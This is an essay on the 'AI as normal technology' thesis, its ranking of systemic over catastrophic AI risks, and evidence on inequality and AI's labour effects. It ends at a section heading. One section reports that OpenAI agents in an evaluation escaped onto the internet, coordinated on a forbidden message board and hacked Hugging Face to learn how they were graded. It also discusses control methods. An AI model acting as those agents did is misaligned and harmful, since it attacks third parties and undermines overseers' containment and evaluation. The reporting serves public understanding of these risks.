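# The systemic AI risks that the "AI as normal technology" view puts first, and the case for each

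## What the normal-technology view is and which risks it names

AI as normal technology is the view that artificial intelligence will spread through society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. In their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they criticized dubious and harmful AI products already in use. The essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario of imminent superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and commentators have contrasted the two ever since.

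Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if the normal-technology view is right, gradual social harms such as inequality and concentrated power matter more than the sudden catastrophes that dominate much of the debate about AI safety.

### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They describe AI as a tool and reject the idea that it is something like a separate species. They predict that people will be able to keep control of it and that its large economic effects will take decades. They want governments to avoid drastic interventions and treat AI like earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning those used across most of the economy.

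The word "normal" has misled many readers. A normal technology, in this sense, can be transformative, keep improving and have unpredictable effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote lecture at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan said that AI is a transformative technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call the social effects of AI three to five years ahead "anyone's guess". They note that most observers did not foresee how common AI companions would become, and that the AI manipulation of elections many had expected had not materialized.

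*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the name. Narayanan has described a fairly near future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI systems. Such systems would seem to need something close to human thought, which hardly seems normal. The complaint applies more to the title than to the thesis, which concerns how a technology reaches society and does not put a low limit on what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" to distance themselves from people who treat AI as an exception to history.

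### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to everyday use into three stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the social process by which use of the products spreads, and for a disruptive technology it may require new laws, habits and ways of organizing firms. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, applies these stages to legal practice. Producing the next version of a language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion.

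In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the last stage into early adoption and adaptation, which move at different speeds. Individuals who make simple apps with an AI code editor are early adopters. Adaptation comes later and often takes collective action, because organizations and laws have to change along with the users.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electrification. They rely on the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers.

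Narayanan and Kapoor cite more recent evidence about AI itself. They and their colleagues had compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as scoring criminal defendants for risk, and found that most still ran on decades-old statistical techniques. They also reinterpret a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now more than two years old and is a poor guide to present use. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends more on the historical argument. They openly assume that AI resembles past technologies closely enough for the old patterns to hold, unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

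This account leads to the view's central claim about danger, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. A hiring model, for example, begins to do harm when employers use it to screen applicants, and the amount of harm depends on things outside the model, such as discrimination law and whether applicants can appeal to a human. Narayanan made the same point about power on the podcast *Hard Fork*, calling it "a property both of the AI system and the environment" and adding that people control that environment (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025). If so, governments, firms and users have many places to intervene, and the speed of research is less of a worry in itself.

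### Systemic, catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of sudden harm on a vast scale. For example, a terrorist group could use AI to help it build and release a biological weapon.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips gains control of the world's resources, including those people need to survive, and turns them into paperclips.

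A systemic risk is a large-scale harm that goes beyond the immediate effects of any one AI system. If thousands of firms each use AI to hold down wages a little, inequality may grow across a whole country although no single system caused it. (The term has narrower meanings in banking and in EU law.)

Narayanan and Kapoor think that accidents, arms races, deliberate misuse and misalignment (an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user) could all be catastrophic or existential. They consider systemic risks unlikely to be existential but "still extremely serious".

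### The list of systemic harms

Their list has eleven entries, which they give in a single sentence and do not sort. Four headings cover it, one of them imperfectly.

| Heading | Harms on Narayanan and Kapoor's list |
|---|---|
| Inequality | Massive job losses in specific occupations; worsening labour conditions; increasing inequality |
| Eroded social trust | Erosion of social trust; pollution of the information ecosystem; decline of the free press |
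| Algorithmic monoculture | Entrenched bias and discrimination (the nearest match) |
| Entrenched corporate or state power | Concentration of power; democratic backsliding; mass surveillance; authoritarianism |

Some entries could belong in more than one row. For instance, discrimination widens inequality, and a weak press helps authoritarian governments.

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision makers or products rely on the same model, or on models that make the same errors. It is an imperfect fit because it is not on the list. Narayanan and Kapoor raise it later in the essay as a danger of nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Bias belongs with it because a biased model does wider damage when many employers or lenders use it.

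Narayanan and Kapoor rank the eleven harms only as a group. If AI is normal technology, they write, these risks are "far more important than the catastrophic ones", because they come from people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests. They do not say whether lost trust, lost jobs or surveillance is worst. A few remarks elsewhere in the essay hint at priorities. They describe business practices that magnify inequality as the most common way people's use of AI does harm, but that is a claim about frequency. They also call a company with enough power to take civilization down with it a bigger problem than the accidents it might cause, but accidents are not among the eleven harms.

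The passage that contains the list is also short, at four paragraphs, and offers one historical precedent, the Industrial Revolution, which brought rapid urbanization with harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality. Elsewhere, "AI as Normal Technology" mentions substantial job losses among copywriters and translators, and describes many of the deals between AI companies and news publishers as exploitative. It leaves out military AI on the grounds that the subject involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. The essay names the harms and suggests why they are plausible, but it doesn't make a case for each one, so most of the evidence has to come from other researchers.

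### Who holds the view

Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who shares their causal account of how AI comes to affect society subscribes to the thesis, whatever particular effects that person expects. They call the thesis "a very weak claim", one that strikes many readers as almost tautological, and they report that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries already thought along the same lines. Someone can therefore accept the thesis without accepting the list of harms. An economist could agree that AI will spread slowly, through institutions that people control, and still expect inequality to fall.

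By this test, the proponents are Narayanan, Kapoor and those who accept their causal account. The technology publisher O'Reilly published an enthusiastic endorsement of the essay. The journalist Derek Thompson comes close to being a proponent. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praises the essay as among the wisest writing on AI and says that its argument fits much of the evidence so far, then asks what would follow if it were wrong. He also shows that "normal" technologies can cause a lot of trouble. Railways, Standard Oil and AT&T produced bubbles or monopolies that required government intervention, and meatpacking and coal mining went through a period of "safety chaos" before regulators caught up.

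Other scholars share the worries, or the dislike of superintelligence scenarios, but don't clearly share Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, for example, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), call it a scandal that a 1990s science-fiction dream of machines rapidly becoming superintelligent still shapes debate.

A reader can also coherently accept only half of the view, because its economic and safety arguments overlap little, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. The economic argument is that better models do not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI systems even when those systems are not perfectly aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) answers a critic who finds the economic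 picture so far consistent with a normal general-purpose technology, but thinks that the dangers of AI in cyberattacks and biology justify extraordinary government measures.

### Later restatements

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor summarized their thesis as a causal claim that a long chain of steps separates a more capable model from an effect on society, and that people can intervene at many of them. They also made a correction relevant to systemic harms. The original essay had recommended resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage, mainly as a defence against catastrophes, and they said they should have been clearer about its role against more diffuse risks.

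They also claimed that the framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve their own capabilities, because many limits on what AI can do lie outside the systems. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor. By July 2026, this reservation was part of the main claim. Narayanan told an audience in Seoul that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will achieve recursive self-improvement by 2028, according to Thompson.

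A larger revision followed in September 2026. That summer, during an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had paid too little attention to safety risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The incident contradicts the simple rule that harm begins at deployment. It has less bearing on the list of systemic harms, because inequality or loss of trust on a national scale still requires wide use of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that many of their distinctive claims have held up.

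In October 2026, Narayanan presented the case to a general audience in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. The episode's published description gives a modest version of the thesis, that AI is close enough to past revolutionary technologies that people already have a road map for dealing with it.

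## Why ordinary uses of AI are ranked above catastrophes

Narayanan and Kapoor rank systemic risks above catastrophic ones in a few sentences of an essay that they wrote to state a worldview, not to defend a single proposition. A reader has to assemble the argument from several parts of the essay. It has five premises:

1. AI spreads gradually, and people keep control of it.
2. People and organizations use AI to advance their own interests.
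3. When they do, AI amplifies instabilities that society already has.
4. Earlier transformative technologies disrupted societies in the same way.
5. Catastrophic misalignment is "speculative", in the sense that its true probability may be zero.

If all five are true, ordinary use of AI will almost certainly do some large-scale harm, while the most feared catastrophe may be impossible. The ranking matters for policy because measures against one group of risks can worsen the other. For example, requiring licences for powerful models might help governments contain a superintelligence but would leave fewer companies in the market.

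### AI as an amplifier

Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI serves as "an amplifier of existing instabilities in our society". In their view, AI can do harm even when it works exactly as its users want. Their example is news publishers, who cannot bargain collectively and so accept poor terms when AI companies want their articles. The publishers are weak because of how the market works, and AI gives stronger companies a new reason to exploit that weakness.

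This helps to explain why Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about accidents. A company whose AI system causes accidents loses customers and may face lawsuits, so they expect market forces to encourage reasonable care in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps. But a company profits when it uses AI to get more work out of its staff for the same pay, so competition rewards the practice.

However, the amplifier argument gives the direction of the harm but not its size. It also leaves out the people whom AI might help to resist. Narayanan and Kapoor argue elsewhere in the essay that in cybersecurity AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws first. Unions, journalists and small firms might gain from AI in a similar way. Whether AI widens or narrows an existing imbalance depends on who can make better use of it, and determining that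 requires evidence about each harm.

### The Industrial Revolution as precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor cite one precedent for these harms, the Industrial Revolution, but give no figures for it. The best-known figures come from the economic historian Robert Allen. He named the period of stagnant British wages "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the poverty of English workers.

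Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compared output per worker with the real wage, meaning the wage adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. Over the next sixty years the pattern changed, and output per worker rose by 90% while the real wage rose by 123%. Allen's yearly growth rates show that the gap was widest in the early nineteenth century:

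| Period | Growth of output per worker, per year | Growth of real wage, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Workers' share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth, and did not recover until around 1900. The share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%.

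Some historians blame bad luck for the stagnant wages: poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars, and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen thinks that the cause lay in the process of growth. He built a model of the economy in which investment depends on the income of property owners. New technology increased the demand for capital, which was scarce, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20%. Owners saved part of their profits and invested them. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to make full use of the technology, and wages began to rise along with output. If AI followed this course, its owners would gain first and workers might wait for decades. (Whether AI is already affecting wages is a separate question.)

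Several economists have used Engels' pause as a warning about AI. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) used newer estimates of British output to check whether it supports that warning. He found that output per worker rose by 38% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%. He also noted that the 12% figure for wages came from the historian Charles Feinstein's index, and that Allen's own index gives 18%. With these figures, wages still lagged behind output per worker, but by less than the earlier figures suggested.

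Crafts's larger correction is to the labour share, which equals wL/pY, where w is the average money wage, L the number of workers, p the price of output and Y the quantity produced. This can be rewritten as (w/p) divided by (Y/L), which is the wage relative to the price of output, divided by output per worker. Allen had measured wages against the cost of living instead. The difference is large because the price of British exports such as cotton textiles fell quickly, while the cost of living did not fall as fast. A worker could therefore afford little more than before and still receive the same fraction of the value of what the country produced. Crafts calculated that the labour share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Profits also grew as a share of income, at the expense of landowners.

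Allen had anticipated part of this problem. When he recalculated the labour share in money values, it still fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, though he had to rely on older estimates of national income. Other historians think workers did much better than either account suggests. Gregory Clark puts the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 at 46.5%, which would mean wages outpaced output, but Allen and Crafts prefer the lower figures.

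Crafts concludes that anyone looking for a case of rapid labour-saving technology sharply reducing the labour share "must look elsewhere". He sees the period mainly as one of slow productivity growth. The population was also growing unusually fast. He estimates that, if the pattern of earlier centuries had held, the extra people would have reduced real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, wages rose by 11.6% between 1770 and 1820.

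The precedent therefore supports a weaker claim than the popular one. Living standards probably lagged behind output for longer than most people's working lives, and wage figures don't capture the crowded cities and harsh conditions that Narayanan and Kapoor mention. But the evidence that the new machines shifted income from workers to owners is much less certain than Allen's figures suggest.

Another objection is that AI may not resemble steam power in the relevant ways. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for arguing that because AI's effects arrive gradually, AI is continuous with past technologies. A new kind of technology could also arrive gradually. The post accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, though for different reasons.

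### What makes a risk speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" in a technical sense, which they illustrate with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers estimated that it had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so unless someone intervened, the true probability was 0% or 100%. The 2% reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

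"AI as Normal Technology" calls a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero and research could provide the answer. The asteroid was a speculative risk in this sense. Nuclear war is not, because an analyst who puts its risk in the next decade at 10% is mostly expressing how unpredictable events are, and more observations are unlikely to resolve that uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same class as the asteroid because the best-known scenarios rest on assumptions that may be false. A machine that turns the world into paperclips would first need a great deal of power, and they argue that organizations do not hand important decisions to a system that has not worked reliably on lesser ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut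 it down and redesign it. A deceptive system might pass such tests and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's inner workings and use other AI systems to help catch it.

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, rejects the whole category. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that nuclear war does not differ from AI catastrophe in the way Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. Forecasters disagree sharply about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or lower, and another quarter put it at 40% or higher. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would give either event a probability of 0% or 100%. The group concedes that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast, but only as a matter of degree.

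The AI Futures Project's other argument is that setting speculative risks aside is dangerous. It cites a March 2020 column in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" saw how fast it was spreading and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely, because most of the world does not change quickly most of the time. The AI Futures Project compares Narayanan and Kapoor to the base-raters and accuses them of treating deep uncertainty as if it were safety.

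The objection is partly unfair, because the essay recommends more research on AI risks, early warning systems and readiness to change course, and the AI Futures Project admits that the essay contains no explicit advice to neglect speculative risks. But the objection still weakens the ranking. The true probability of a catastrophe may be zero, but it may also be well above zero, and the asteroid example suggests that people should investigate before deciding how much to worry.

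The label also applies to fewer risks than the ranking does. Narayanan and Kapoor rank systemic risks above all the catastrophic ones, including misuse, but they call the risk of bioweapons "real". They worry less about misuse because they think existing defences, such as restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment, should also work against attackers who use AI. If those defences turned out to be poor, the ranking would be hard to defend even if misalignment were impossible.

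"Far more important" is better read as a judgement about where the evidence is and where people can usefully act now. It cannot be the result of multiplying each harm's probability by its size, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for AI catastrophes on the grounds that there is no set of similar past events and no precise model to base a probability on.

### Whether slow diffusion leaves time to act

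The premise that AI will spread gradually seems to weaken the case for ranking the risks of ordinary use above catastrophes. If AI takes decades to spread, governments and firms should have time to prevent rising inequality or loss of trust as well as catastrophes.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that time helps only when people can see who caused a harm, and they compare transport with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Self-driving car companies with better safety practices have done better in the market. Waymo was cautious and took the lead, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Companies in older industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking raced to cut corners on safety until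 regulation made them bear the costs.

Social media has gone differently. The algorithms that choose what users see are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. But it is extremely hard to show that a particular product caused a particular harm, and the research remains inconclusive, so companies had little reason to change. TikTok's success even pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations in their feeds, and regulators were slow to respond. Transport also had a head start, since societies have had more than a century to develop safety standards for it. In the early decades of the car, few people thought manufacturers were responsible for safety.

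The comparison explains how a slow harm can continue until institutions can no longer stop it. Many systemic harms resemble the social media case, since nobody can identify the AI system that caused a national decline in trust. Harms that are hard to attribute are also hard to prove. The research on social media might be inconclusive because the harm is diffuse or because it is smaller than critics believe, and the same doubt applies to some of the harms on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. Mass surveillance, by contrast, may be easy to trace to a government, but that government is also the institution that would have to stop it.

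The AI Futures Project denies that institutions have that much time. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor looked at cautious ones such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis. Individual doctors did not wait for their hospitals to adopt AI. The group cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures show how many people have used a tool, not how much of their work depends on it, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about earlier surveys. If the AI Futures Project is right, though, the premise of gradual change is weaker but the systemic harms are no less worrying, because employers and regulators have less chance to control the effects of technology that enters workplaces without anyone's approval.

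### Whether the cause is AI or capitalism

These harms may not be AI risks at all. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang said in 2021 that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) develops the point with the example of an AI assistant for a doctor. The assistant could free the doctor to spend more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The technology is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which one happens.

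Schneier and Sanders classify AI's mistakes and its tendency to flatter users as technological problems, though they add that the flattery persists because of developers' choices. They attribute other issues, such as who benefits from AI and whether it takes revenue from publishers, to capitalist incentives. They cite Apertus as an example of different incentives. Swiss public institutions built this model with properly licensed data, public computers and hydropower.

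Narayanan and Kapoor invite this objection by saying that their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They also make a similar argument about bioterrorism, which they say is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already widely available online. By that standard, a company that uses AI to squeeze its workers is a capitalism risk, and it seems inconsistent to count the workers' losses as harm from AI but not the terrorist's attack.

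The best reply is the amplifier argument, which says that a harm can have two causes, and that AI is one of them if it makes the harm worse than it would have been otherwise. Schneier and Sanders make a similar point when they write that capitalism steers technology and technology steers markets. But Narayanan and Kapoor would then have to apply the same test to bioterrorism and ask how much easier AI makes an attack. Anyone who blames AI for growing inequality would also have to show how much of it would have happened anyway.

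"Capitalism" is also too narrow a name for the other cause. It fits low pay and monopoly well, but a government that uses AI to watch its critics is not responding to the market. The objection is strongest on remedies. Schneier and Sanders want higher taxes on profits with redistribution, stronger antitrust enforcement and wider duties for corporations. None of these is specific to AI, and people could favour all of them without any view on how the technology will develop.

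### The loss-of-control incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face incident challenges two of the premises, that people keep control of AI and that catastrophic misalignment is speculative. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board they were not supposed to have. OpenAI had set the agents an evaluation but did not intend them to break into another company's systems while working on it, so their behaviour fits the essay's own definition of misalignment.

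Kapoor and Narayanan describe two rival interpretations of the hack. Many AI safety researchers saw an alignment crisis, and they expect such incidents to become more common and more damaging as agents become more capable and better at concealing their reasoning. Many cybersecurity practitioners saw a company that had neglected basic precautions, and did not think the hack showed a new level of skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives some support to both interpretations, since it discusses misalignment in training and the coverage of the company's safeguards.

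Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position that leans towards the security interpretation. They say the hack would have been prevented by known methods of control, which are ways to limit what an agent can do even if it is misaligned. They don't consider control a solved problem, and they think it will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. They expect extra money to achieve more in control than in alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

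Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had trusted companies too much. They also say that they underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, and so did not foresee how quickly it would improve at hacking. They now call AI-enabled cyberattacks an urgent risk and accept that better agents might give attackers the advantage over defenders, whereas the original essay expected AI to favour the defence.

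They also find some support in the incidents for their view that dangerous behaviour will become visible gradually, while it is still fairly harmless, so that people have time to respond. The agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. But if some agents had hidden their traces well, nobody would know, so the incidents that came to light cannot show that all dangerous behaviour is easy to detect.

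The incidents weaken the paperclip argument more. That argument depends on an unreliable system failing in a harmless setting before anyone trusts it with something important. OpenAI's agents were in such a setting, an evaluation, when they got out and attacked a real company, so testing did not contain them. This doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, but like a new measurement in the asteroid example, it makes a true probability of zero harder to believe.

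Some critics of the AI industry put ordinary harms first without relying on the whole argument. Marx (2026), in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, said that generative AI is harming people today and dismissed the alternative as science fiction. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public debate in September, and blamed misleading metaphors for both the panic and the hype. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, called the problems widespread and multiplying, but saw no "digital demon that kills us all" among them. These critics are right that present harms deserve attention whatever happens later. Kapoor and Narayanan have more to explain, because they treat the incidents as evidence of a real problem but still hold that other problems matter more.

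### The word "normal"

Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, objects from the opposite side that calling AI normal makes its harms seem acceptable. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk on AI in education, she asks what changed between Narayanan and Kapoor's book, which called some AI "snake oil", and their essay. She doubts that AI now works as advertised, and suggests that people have become used to technology companies deceiving them.

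Watters also argues that the phrase makes progress sound inevitable, because describing AI as the latest in a long line of technologies implies that technology can move in only one direction. She draws on the historian David Noble, whose book *Forces of Production* described how corporate and military interests shaped automation in post-war America. In Noble's account, engineers present their work as neutral progress while trying to meet the criteria of the people in power. The public could have chosen differently, and Watters insists that it still can with AI.

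Watters allows that this reading may be ungenerous, and the charge of inevitability is mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own effects, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they say their message is not "nothing to see here, move along". They argue that unpredictable social effects make AI a more serious challenge for institutions. Still, their policy advice gives Watters some grounds for complaint. They want governments to help AI spread so that people can benefit, and to make society resilient to the damage. Watters wants people to consider refusing the technology, an option the essay hardly discusses.

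## Inequality between workers and between workers and owners

In the introduction to their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's downsides will resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, giving inequality as their only example. Their list of harms adds job losses and worsening labour conditions.

The worries are that workers in some occupations will lose their jobs or bargaining power, that pay gaps between workers will widen, and that income will shift from workers as a group to the people who own companies, machines and software. Any of these could happen without the others. If AI replaced highly paid financial analysts, for example, pay gaps would narrow, while the banks' shareholders might keep what the analysts used to earn.

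### How automation divides income

Economists often analyse these claims with a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in a series of papers, including *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The model treats production as a set of tasks. People perform some of them, and machines or software, which count as capital, perform the rest. New technology then affects workers in three ways:

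- **Displacement effect:** capital takes over tasks that people used to perform, so a smaller share of income goes to labour.
- **Productivity effect:** production becomes cheaper and total output rises, which increases demand for people in the tasks they still perform.
- **New-task effect:** technology creates tasks that people do better than machines, so labour's share of income rises again.

The new-task effect has been large in the past. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

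A simple example shows how the effects combine. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each of which always receives 1% of total income. People perform 60 of them, so the labour share is 60%. Capital then takes over 10 of those tasks, and the labour share falls to 50%. The average wage is

w = sY / L

where s is the labour share, Y is total output and L is the number of workers. If employment does not change, the new wage divided by the old one is (0.5 / 0.6) × (new output / old output). For the wage to stay the same, output must rise by a factor of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, or 20%.

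Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 50%. Output then has to rise by 20%, to $1,200 billion, for total wages to stay at $600 billion. Owners' income rises from $400 billion to $600 billion, so workers are no poorer on average, but owners receive the entire gain. If output rises by only 10%, total wages fall to $550 billion and the average worker loses about 8%. If it rises by 30%, the average worker gains about 8%.

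New tasks improve the outcome for workers. If people take on 5 new tasks that replace 5 tasks capital used to perform, the labour share recovers to 55%. Output then needs to rise by only about 9% to keep the average wage from falling.

A mediocre technology can therefore be worse for wages than an excellent one. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service checkouts and one employee to oversee them. Each remaining worker handles more sales, but the shop employs fewer people and the technology creates little new work for the others. Acemoglu predicted in 2025 that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, or about 0.7% in total. In the 100-task example, a 0.7% rise in output would make up for workers losing less than half a task. AI has improved a great deal since that forecast, which may prove much too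 low, but it shows how workers could lose a lot even if AI's benefits are small.

The assumption of fixed shares is a simplification. When machines make something very cheap, people may spend less on it in total and more of their income on things that still require human work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen, arguing that the value of automated tasks tends to fall sharply compared with the cost of human labour, and that workers move to tasks that haven't been automated yet. The example also considers only the average wage, which can rise even as a translator loses most of their clients.

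### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the best-known evidence that AI may already be reducing demand for some workers. Their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, was first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by "exposure", an estimate of how far language models could speed up or take over an occupation's tasks, and tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

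Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it as an assistant. One possible reason young people were affected is that AI is good at "codified" knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Recent graduates have plenty of it but less of the tacit knowledge that comes with experience.

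The harm is severe for a small group, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job loss. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%.

They also warn that they have not shown AI to be the cause. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates could produce the same pattern. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for young workers was 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced it to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8, which was no longer statistically significant.

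How much this matters depends on what education is a proxy for. If the pandemic disrupted students' learning and made graduates less attractive to employers, part of the original gap is unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces the knowledge that formal education provides, adjusting for education removes some of AI's effect from the estimate.

The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because exposed occupations boomed in 2020 and some of their later decline was a return to normal. But that return was complete by November 2022, and the gap kept growing for more than three years afterward.

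The weaker pattern in national surveys is a bigger difficulty. In the American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations grew by 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no change. In the ADP data, it grew by 13.2 points over the same period, but ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

### What national statistics show

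Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, to look for signs that AI was harming graduates' employment in the summer of 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because so many are looking for a first job, so Fairlie and Wu compared that summer with earlier ones.

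They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates relative to either older graduates or young people without a degree. When they also counted people who wanted a job but were not actively searching for one, the unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher but still showed no significant increase in 2026.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the whole labour market. Its early results, presented in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, show broad stability in the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Large-scale automation by AI should have reduced the number of people working in the occupations most at risk. In its update of October 14, 2026, the lab still found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as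 Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

These results are compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, so even a large change in their prospects hardly affects the total. And a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop still counts as employed. But the national figures contradict any claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment.

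### Two Danish studies of firms that use AI

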